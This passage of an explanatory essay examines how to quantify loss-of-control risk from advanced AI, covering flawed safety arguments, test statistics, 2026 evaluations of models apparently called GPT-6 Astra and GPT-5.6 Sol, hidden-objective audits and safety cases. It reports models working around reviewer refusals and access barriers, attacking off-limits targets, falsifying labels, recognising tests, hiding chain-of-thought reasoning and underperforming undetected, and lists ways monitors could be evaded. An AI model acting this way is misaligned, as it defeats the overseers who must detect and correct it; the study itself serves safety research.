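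If Buck was right, Compton did what Rudner recommends and judged how much risk the stakes allowed. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million risk meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". By that standard, beating a rival could hardly justify the risk. Yet according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, fear of a German bomb persuaded Compton and Oppenheimer to press ahead while they tried to quantify the risk. The Americans accepted whatever risk they thought remained partly to beat a rival that, according to Inside Science, had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942.

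### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but he could have made a mistake, and his estimate of the danger took no account of that possibility. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

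> P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a developer argues that the chance of losing control of a model is one in a million. The argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of losing control is 5 percent. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.05, or 500 in a million. The total is about 500 times the developer's figure, and it would hardly change if the developer refined its estimate to one in a billion.

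A 1 percent chance of a flaw is not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who know that lives depend on their arithmetic, make dosing errors about 1 to 2 percent of the time. In 1954 the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the underlying theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

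The same thing happened with a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Before physicists switched the collider on, the analysis put the risk that it would turn the earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the earth or the stars we can see. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. The collider had run for five years before anyone published this flaw. A corrected analysis still found the risk to be tiny, so the original conclusion was true even though the argument for it was flawed.

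An even smaller number concerned the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that somebody had made a mistake was bound to be far greater.

A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is almost zero, the true risk can't be much lower. They also address the objection that, because no argument is certain to be sound, their reasoning would forbid people even to drop a pencil. They answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Advanced AI does have a plausible way, through a capable system that resists correction, so the risks of acting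 and not acting do not cancel out.

The weak point of the method is P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. Häggström notes that no model released so far has caused a society-wide disaster. Few of those models can have had a safety argument strong enough to support odds of a million to one, so the risk without a sound argument must have been fairly low for them. It could be much higher for a model that can prevent people from shutting it down, and experience with earlier models is little help in estimating how much higher.

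A government can still reduce the total risk in two ways. It can require containment and shutdown procedures that would work even if the main argument failed, which lowers P(X | not A). It can also ask for a second argument. If two arguments each have an independent 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example above falls from about 500 in a million to about six. Physicists at CERN similarly argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, and that if they did not evaporate and were dangerous, cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see. Two arguments for an AI system's safety would probably fail together if they relied on the same tests.

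### What a run of clean tests can show

Instead of arguing that a model is safe, a developer could run it many times and count the failures. Let f be the chance of failure in one episode, meaning one complete task or conversation. The chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, testers need enough episodes that a model with exactly that failure rate would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

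> (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

That requires about 30,000 representative episodes with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. If the developer retrains the model to correct the fault, the testers should, strictly speaking, start again because they are testing a new model.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used the same formula at NASA to show why testing alone can't establish the reliability of flight software. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. They also asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would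 have to remove 23 bugs before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

Aircraft makers overcome this problem by understanding what they build. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n if engineers know nothing else about the system. If they have already examined the design closely and are 95 percent confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours make a further 10n likely to pass without a failure. A manufacturer can therefore test for 10,000 hours, fly the first few aircraft for 100,000 hours in total, and use that record to justify the following year.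 Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers don't currently understand AI systems well enough to do this. They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler systems that engineers can check by conventional methods and that stop the AI when it goes wrong.

AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so 30,000 episodes are within reach, but making those episodes representative is much harder. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, testers must draw their cases at random from real use, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. Evaluation awareness and changing conditions of use make the first two requirements especially hard to meet for AI, and a tester who misses a successful deception will record a failure as a success.

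Even a valid test result of one failure in 10,000 episodes might not be good enough. At a million episodes a day, a model with that failure rate would fail about 100 times a day. This could be tolerable if people can notice and repair the failures, but not if even a tiny fraction of them led to a loss of control, and testers could not safely measure that fraction.

### No agreed limit

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the existential risks people associate with artificial general intelligence might require a failure rate of about 10⁻¹², a thousand times stricter than the 10⁻⁹ per hour they give for aircraft. They call all such figures speculative. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻¹² per hour through testing alone would take a developer over 100 million years of operation.

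The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is much more permissive. He calls the extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and Häggström reports that Aaronson puts his own at 2 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that is 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson reasons that humanity faces many other dangers and AI might save it from them, so he too weighs the risk of going ahead against the risk of holding back. Beth Barnes, who heads the independent evaluator METR, said on a podcast that she would expect the world to agree that "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation are not worth taking to get AI's benefits sooner (quoted in The Irish Times, *‘You should freak out’*). She and Aaronson may disagree more about what people would lose by waiting than about how bad extinction would be. Häggström says only that his own limit is far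 above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

Companies and regulators have tended to set other kinds of limits. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, graded dangerous capabilities from low to critical and tied release decisions to the grades. The grades describe what a model can do, so comparing them with a break-even risk also requires knowing how likely the model is to escape control. The European Commission has hired METR and others to build tools for judging the danger of loss of control. The contract documents quoted by The Irish Times define loss of control by the large-scale threats to safety or security it could cause, and give no tolerable probability.

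Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, and three of his students want developers to calculate the chance that a highly advanced AI would escape human control, much as Compton's colleagues assessed the danger that an atomic bomb would ignite the air (PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*). Such a calculation would at least let others criticize a developer's assumptions. Someone would still have to decide how low the chance must be and allow for mistakes in the calculation.

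Häggström doubts that anyone could ask every person affected for informed consent, because if each had a veto, no large project could go ahead. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Writing in August 2025, he saw no sign of either.

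## What alignment research can show about a model today

Even after a government decides how much risk to accept, it needs evidence about particular models. Alignment researchers gather this evidence by watching how a model behaves, reading the reasoning it writes out, and examining its internal computations. Some of the most detailed public evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and compared with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

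### Predicting dangerous behaviour from cheap tests

Nobody can safely test a real loss of control, so Huang and colleagues asked in November 2026 whether cheap tests could predict how a model would behave in longer and riskier simulations. They calculate a loss-of-control score by multiplying three ratings, which are based on 13 narrower traits.

| Rating | Traits behind it |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) |
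| Harm-enabling capability | Acting autonomously, carrying out cyberattacks, and knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion | Recognising the situation, hiding abilities, deceiving, persuading, and sabotaging controls |

Researchers used 29 tasks to measure traits including self-preservation. To test for self-preservation, they found dilemmas that a model always answered the same way, changed them so that the usual answer threatened the model's survival, and counted how often the model switched answers.

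The team then simulated 400 cases, made up of 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, in which an agent could pursue a harmful goal inside a contained environment. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, acted as the monitor. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful goal and the monitor missed it. The team tested 13 models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ten models from Chinese companies. None of them was a flagship model of late 2026.

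Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, so the score accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in failure rates between models. With only thirteen models, a standard formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95, which is too narrow if the five models from Alibaba's Qwen family resemble one another. When Huang and colleagues compared individual scenarios instead of averages, the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

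A regulator could use such a score to decide which models to examine first, but not as the probability that a model will escape control. The scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17, yet one model in that range, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 32 percent of the simulated cases. Some of the correlation may also come from the design, because each scenario combines three of the traits that the simpler tests measure, and the same researchers devised both the scenarios and the tests. In some scenarios the instructions push the agent towards the harmful act. A failure there shows that the model will follow bad instructions, but not that it would form a harmful aim by itself.

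Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score in contained simulations and that the field needs more realistic ones. They have shown that results in one artificial setting help predict results in another, but a government also needs to know how well either predicts what happens in real use.

### How closely tests resemble real use

OpenAI learned in the summer of 2026 that its pre-deployment tests had missed new kinds of failure in a model trained for very long tasks. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the failures appeared after it gave some staff access to the model. OpenAI then paused access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole runs. The episode supports limited internal trials, but it also means that the clean test results had been misleading.

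OpenAI tried to make its tests of Astra more like real work. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers took 54,218 tasks that employees had given the company's coding agent and had each model redo the final step, while another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. To check the realism, they showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated. The judge picked the simulated record as the real one 42.6 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

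Astra received 34 flags, about one per 1,600 tasks, for serious misbehaviour such as deleting stored data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Sol received 73 such flags.

OpenAI also gave both models harder tests, and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception in AI models, added its own.

| Unwanted behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
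| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted, off-limits target during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data labels (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI wrote the tests in the first two rows after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned to pass them specifically. It wrote the off-limits target test after the Hugging Face break-in and says it did not build training exercises to match it. A model that does well on unfamiliar tests has probably learned something broader than the answers. Together, the five results are good evidence that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol.

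Tests don't show that Astra reliably respects restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that were hard to solve honestly. In 60 of 499 runs where the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software suppliers that were not part of its assignment. When the rules more clearly forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Clearer instructions made these attacks much rarer, but a company can't write an explicit rule for every situation an agent will meet.

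Astra did worse in AISI's later comparison, reported on 28 September. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent. The difference may come partly from hacking skill, which an agent needs to complete the attack. A government that wants to know how often an attack would succeed still has to count successes in test runs.

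Astra's good results did not carry over to its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the newer model's release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves in a share *f* of all other cases. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, researchers will observe misbehaviour at the rate

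> observed rate = (1 − a) × f.

In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is then twice the observed rate, and if it recognises 99 percent of them, the true rate is 100 times the observed rate. An observed rate of 0.17 percent, like Apollo's for Astra, could therefore correspond to a true rate of 0.34 percent or of 17 percent. But a model may also recognise a test and behave just as it would otherwise, so testers can't tell how far to correct a result unless they know how often the model recognised the test and whether that changed what it did.

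Models now recognize more often that they are being tested. In a 2025 training experiment at OpenAI, evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. OpenAI reports that in the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this awareness 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. GPT-5.5, an older model, did so in 27.7 percent at the same high setting. These figures come from different tests and don't form a single trend, but in each comparison between an older and a newer model, the newer one showed more signs of awareness.

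Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. Given the model's high level of awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. That includes the most impressive result in the table above, the fall in falsification from 36 percent to 0.17 percent.

OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness by excluding every coding task in which either model mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol on the remaining tasks. However, this correction would not exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

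Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the attacks are weak evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then went beyond their assignments. A model that behaves badly only when it believes its environment is simulated is still dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong.

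A model can also know about oversight without acting against it. In tests by Huang and colleagues, models averaged 0.71 out of 1 for recognising their situation, but only 0.18 for hiding their abilities and 0.21 for sabotaging controls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly aware of its situation but rarely acted on that awareness, while Gemini 3 Pro did so much more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that alignment training may explain the difference. If so, a government should not treat awareness as a sign of bad intent, but it should give less weight to a highly aware model's good behaviour in tests.

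### Reading the model's reasoning

Most frontier models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer, usually another AI model, can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports that in July 2025 researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other institutions called this a rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions, but warned that it might not last. They did not know how much models reason in writing because they have to and how much because they tend to. If a hard task requires written reasoning, a model can't hide that reasoning without getting worse at the task. But if the model only tends to reason in writing, it could lose that tendency in the next round of training.

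OpenAI measures monitorability by having Astra perform tasks whose true outcome the researchers know and asking a second model what Astra did. The score depends on how often this monitor spots the behaviour in question (the true positive rate) and how often it correctly finds nothing (the true negative rate). In its simplest form,

> score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80 percent of misbehaviour and clears 90 percent of innocent runs scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the misbehaviour but scores zero because it clears no innocent runs.

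Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor was given only the chain of thought, and at most lengths it also scored lower when the monitor was given both the reasoning and the actions. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote as much as Sol, most of the difference disappeared, except in a few tests where Astra gave an innocent-looking reason for an answer that something else had influenced.

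Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol. Some of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In one test, however, the score rose because Astra was worse at hiding a violation, and OpenAI says it was no less inclined to hide it.

OpenAI also tested how well its models control what they write in their chains of thought. Researchers gave each model an ordinary problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. For chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. When researchers asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, it answered correctly, but its chain of thought described a sunlit desk and would not have shown a monitor how it reached the answer.

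When researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, even by monitors built to catch this. In sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with full visibility caught nearly all attempts, but the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give an attempt the top priority level, which pages the security team.

OpenAI points out that Astra evaded monitors mostly when instructed to. It also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside text about something else. So for now, evasion may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without written reasoning. But there are more such tasks than there used to be. OpenAI cites AISI results suggesting that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

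Falling monitorability also weakens some of the behavioural evidence. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks by judging the models' chains of thought. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on the detection rate, the share of failures that the monitor catches:

> flags per task = rate of misbehaviour × detection rate.

The monitor raised 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, so Astra had 47 percent as many. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's failures but only 37 percent of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. There is no evidence that detection fell that far, and in some of the other tests researchers could judge Astra by what it did. Still, OpenAI would need to measure the detection rate for both models before a government could conclude from the flags that Astra misbehaved about half as often.

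OpenAI said it was confident that changes to Astra's architecture did not cause the increase in control. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts still worried about one feature, looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes any text. They worried more about the precedent than about the effect on Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that even if the company went no further, others might. A government that relies on readable reasoning depends on a design choice that any of its developers could abandon.

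### Pachocki's condition for going further

Pachocki shares some of that worry. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days after Astra's release, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* also quotes his explanation that the problem gets harder because more capable systems work in situations less and less like their training, where they may not apply the values they learned.

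On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a response in a second essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence", the source of the capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman later backed. He proposed that developers reach certain milestones before passing a threshold. One example is "the development of a successor to CoT monitors", which read a model's chain of thought (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

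He proposed setting the limits partly by perplexity and published OpenAI's figures for its logarithm, which falls as a model's predictions improve. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on tests, because testers have to think of an ability before they can look for it.

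Perplexity would also miss many improvements in capability. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from written reasoning, so a ceiling on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki himself lists this weakness and wants other measurements alongside perplexity.

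The other half of his proposal is less developed. He named no initial limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he also did not say how to measure the monitoring milestone or who would verify it. Such a rule needs a number for monitoring as well as for capability. OpenAI's monitorability score is a possible starting point, but it depends on the choice of tests and the monitor's skill, and a developer could raise it by picking easier cases.

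Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to deteriorate further, and models to become more aware that they are being tested or trained. If he is right, a government would have less reason to trust a 2027 model's test results than the same results from a 2026 model.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal computations, it would be much harder for the model to deceive them, even if it recognised tests and wrote none of its reasoning down. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether such an audit could work. They trained a language model to please the automated graders used in its training, including by exploiting features the graders wrongly rewarded. They then asked four teams, who did not know this objective, to investigate the model.

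In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives," three of four teams found the hidden objective that a model had been trained to pursue. They combined conversations with the model, searches of its training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. That difference may be the most useful result for a state, because an outside evaluator with no access to a model's internals or training data is in the fourth team's position.

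Suppose an audit finds three quarters of hidden objectives and never reports one that isn't there. A clean audit then quadruples the odds that a model has no hidden objective. Someone who put the probability of a hidden objective at 10 percent before the audit would put it at 2.7 percent afterward. That is a substantial improvement, but 2.7 percent is still far too high if the hidden objective could lead to a catastrophe. The figure of three quarters is very uncertain, since it comes from four teams auditing one model. Researchers had planted the objective and knew there was something to find. An objective that arose by accident might be vaguer and leave no obvious trace in the training data.

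In a much larger 2026 successor called AuditBench, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 unwanted behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to disclose it. They then had an AI agent investigate with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools for questioning the models in many different ways. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but several methods that worked well in isolation did not make the agent better at finding the hidden behaviour. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A government therefore can't assume that an auditing method's success rate on one set of planted behaviours will hold for whatever behaviours a developer's training may have produced.

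Gurnee and colleagues published work in July 2026 on verbalizable representations, which are patterns inside a model whose content it could put into words. These patterns are promising for oversight because a monitor might detect a thought that the model could have stated but didn't. However, a model might also rely on patterns that correspond to nothing it could say, and an auditor who found nothing suspicious in the verbalizable patterns would not have ruled those out.

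In September 2026, monitors that read a model's internal activity were not yet ready to replace reading its chain of thought. OpenAI listed them among the alternatives it was investigating, and said it was uncertain whether its efforts would preserve confidence in monitoring as capabilities grew. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

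### Fixing failures that researchers already know about

AI might speed up this research. In a study published in August 2026, AI systems working as automated alignment researchers mitigated all ten failures they were assigned. If such results hold up, developers could use AI to repair known faults much faster than human researchers can.

Even if the ten failures were a random sample of all failures, ten successes out of ten would show with 95 percent confidence only that the method works on more than about 74 percent of all failures. They can't be a random sample, because someone had to know about each failure before setting it as a target. Whatever keeps other failures from being noticed may also make them harder to fix.

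Researchers can estimate how many faults they have missed in the way that biologists count fish. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team finds n₁ faults in a model, a second finds n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is

> N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m.

Suppose one team finds ten faults and the other finds eight, with four in common. The estimated total is 20, and the teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. This works only if the teams search independently. If they use the same methods and share seven faults, the estimated total falls to about 11, which is the number they have already found. They would conclude that almost no faults were left because they had both missed the same ones.

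Repairs can also hide a fault instead of removing it. In his introduction to Paul Christiano's lectures of November 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin summarised Christiano's point that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. Such a model would pass the test that exposed the original fault, and researchers would record a success. To check whether the fault is gone, they need new tests that they did not use in the repair, like those OpenAI wrote after training Astra.

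A developer that tries in good faith to fix a model's flaws may fix only some of them. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to correct its weakest traits, its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32 to 25 percent. It fell to 22 percent when they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect. The model kept almost all of its general ability, so a developer would have little reason not to make these changes. But more than a fifth of the cases still ended in failure, even though the researchers had diagnosed the problems and targeted them.

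Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but Free Press Journal reports that he doubts this progress will match the potential acceleration in building more capable models. Automated research is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law. If a thousand automated researchers worked towards the same flawed measure of honesty, they would find more ways to score well on it that have little to do with honesty.

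### An optimistic and a sceptical reading

Huang and colleagues conclude that researchers can predict, understand and mitigate the risk of losing control before it happens, and that regulators could attach requirements to measured risks. Their finding that equally capable models can differ in risk suggests that training choices matter. Astra's results fit this view, since it is more capable than Sol and also behaved better in most of the tests that OpenAI reported.

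Christiano draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the research of 2026. In his lectures he described developers as in an escalating conflict with the systems they build, called the available fixes "promising but partial", and said that slowing or stopping development along the present path might be necessary. He was speaking for himself, not for the OpenAI Foundation. In his summary, Wiblin says more bluntly that none of the fixes can yet be relied on to work.

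Both readings are compatible with most of the data because they address different questions. Huang and colleagues show that current models differ in measurable ways and that targeted work can improve them. Christiano asks whether the same methods will work on much more capable systems, which nobody has been able to test. For his question, the trend in monitorability matters more than the improvement in behaviour. A developer can correct a badly behaved model if it can see what the model is doing, but it may not learn that a model needs correcting if its monitors no longer work.

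A government could reasonably use the 2026 evidence to choose Astra over Sol for many ordinary tasks, or to demand more safeguards for a model that scored badly. But that evidence does not show that Astra's successors would remain under control once they no longer needed to write down their reasoning.

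## Safety cases: combining the evidence into one argument

A government with test results for a model, an audit of its internals and a score for its monitors still has to judge what they show together. Engineers in other dangerous industries combine such evidence into one argument, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition that requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in one widely used notation.

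AI researchers took up the idea much later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

### How the argument fits together

A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a particular model will not cause a catastrophe in a particular use over the next six months. The author divides this into sub-claims, and divides those again until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. The evidence consists of data and results, such as a record of test runs, and an argument has to connect it to the sub-claims. For example, 30,000 clean test runs support a claim about real use only if someone explains why the tests resemble real use.

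Feakins and his co-authors sketch a safety case whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophe. They divide the argument between two dangers: a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide a different aim. For each danger, they make separate arguments about what the developer did while building the model, when releasing it and afterwards. A sceptical reader can trace any branch of the argument from the top claim down to a particular result.

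Critics attack a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are things that, if true, would undo a claim or break the link between a claim and its evidence. Evaluation awareness, for example, is a defeater for many claims that rest on a model's test results. The author can respond to a defeater by showing that it is false, adding a safeguard, narrowing the claim or lowering the stated confidence. An unanswered defeater leaves the claim without the support it seemed to have, though it doesn't prove the claim false.

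AI developers can argue that a model is unable to do a particular harm, that their controls would stop it if it tried, or that it is trustworthy, meaning that it could do harm but wouldn't. The UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of the first two arguments, applying the inability argument to cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues trace both to a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, one of the first on safety cases for AI. If systems became too advanced for people to judge, developers might have to rely on AI advisers to judge them, but they would then need a safety case for the advisers.

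The argument that a model is incapable of causing serious harm weakens as models improve. The argument that controls would prevent such harm holds for longer, but only until a model can outwit the controls. The argument that a model is trustworthy could in principle hold at any level of ability, but it depends on evidence of alignment, which is becoming less reliable as models recognize when they are being tested and become harder to monitor.

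### How confidence in the parts combines

Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent, M, on its own computers for six months. The company argues that if M tried to escape, staff would stop it in time. The table sets out this argument.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know every way M could get out | Months of attempted break-ins by staff and other models | M finds a weakness that nobody has thought of |
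| The monitor flags any attempt | It caught nearly all the attempts that researchers staged | M can plan an attempt without writing its reasoning down |
| Someone sees the alert and pauses M in time | Drills with the staff on call | Hundreds of agents set off alerts at once |
| Pausing M stops every copy | An inventory of the machines that run M | M has already started a copy elsewhere |

The argument fails if any one of the four sub-claims is false. If the company is 95 percent confident of each, and they are independent, its confidence in the whole argument should be

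> 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

With ten such sub-claims, the combined confidence would be about 60 percent. To be 95 percent confident of all four together, the company would need to be about 98.7 percent confident of each.

Independence makes little difference in this example, because the chance that all four hold is between 80 and 95 percent however they are connected. It is 80 percent if no two are ever false together, and 95 percent if all four are false whenever one is. The chance that M stays under control is higher than the chance that all four hold, because M might never try to escape. If the chance that it tries is 10 percent, the risk of an escape that nobody stops is about 0.1 × 0.19, or 1.9 percent.

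Independence matters much more when a company relies on several safeguards, any one of which would be enough. Suppose that alignment, containment and monitoring each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of the time. But suppose that 2 percent of the time a shared cause disables all three. A flaw in training might give the model a bad aim, for example, and also teach it to look for ways out and to hide its reasoning. The chance that all three fail is then

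> 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021.

That is 2.1 percent, 21 times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the risk only to 2.01 percent, while halving the probability of the shared cause would lower it to 1.1 percent.

A company that tested each safeguard separately would never learn about a weakness they all share. In 1,000 trials of all three together, it should expect one joint failure if the safeguards are independent and about 21 if they share the weakness. The trials would have to include whatever causes the shared failure. If the cause is a flaw in training, the company would have to test the safeguards with models that have that flaw.

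### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published some of the fullest attempts at such an argument for real models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed the models that the company had deployed by that summer and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned autonomous actions by the models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that might arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

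Two Anthropic researchers and METR reviewed the pilot, and METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. The researchers and METR endorsed the conclusion but had reservations about some of the arguments and evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also meant its assessment to cover future models within a specified scope.

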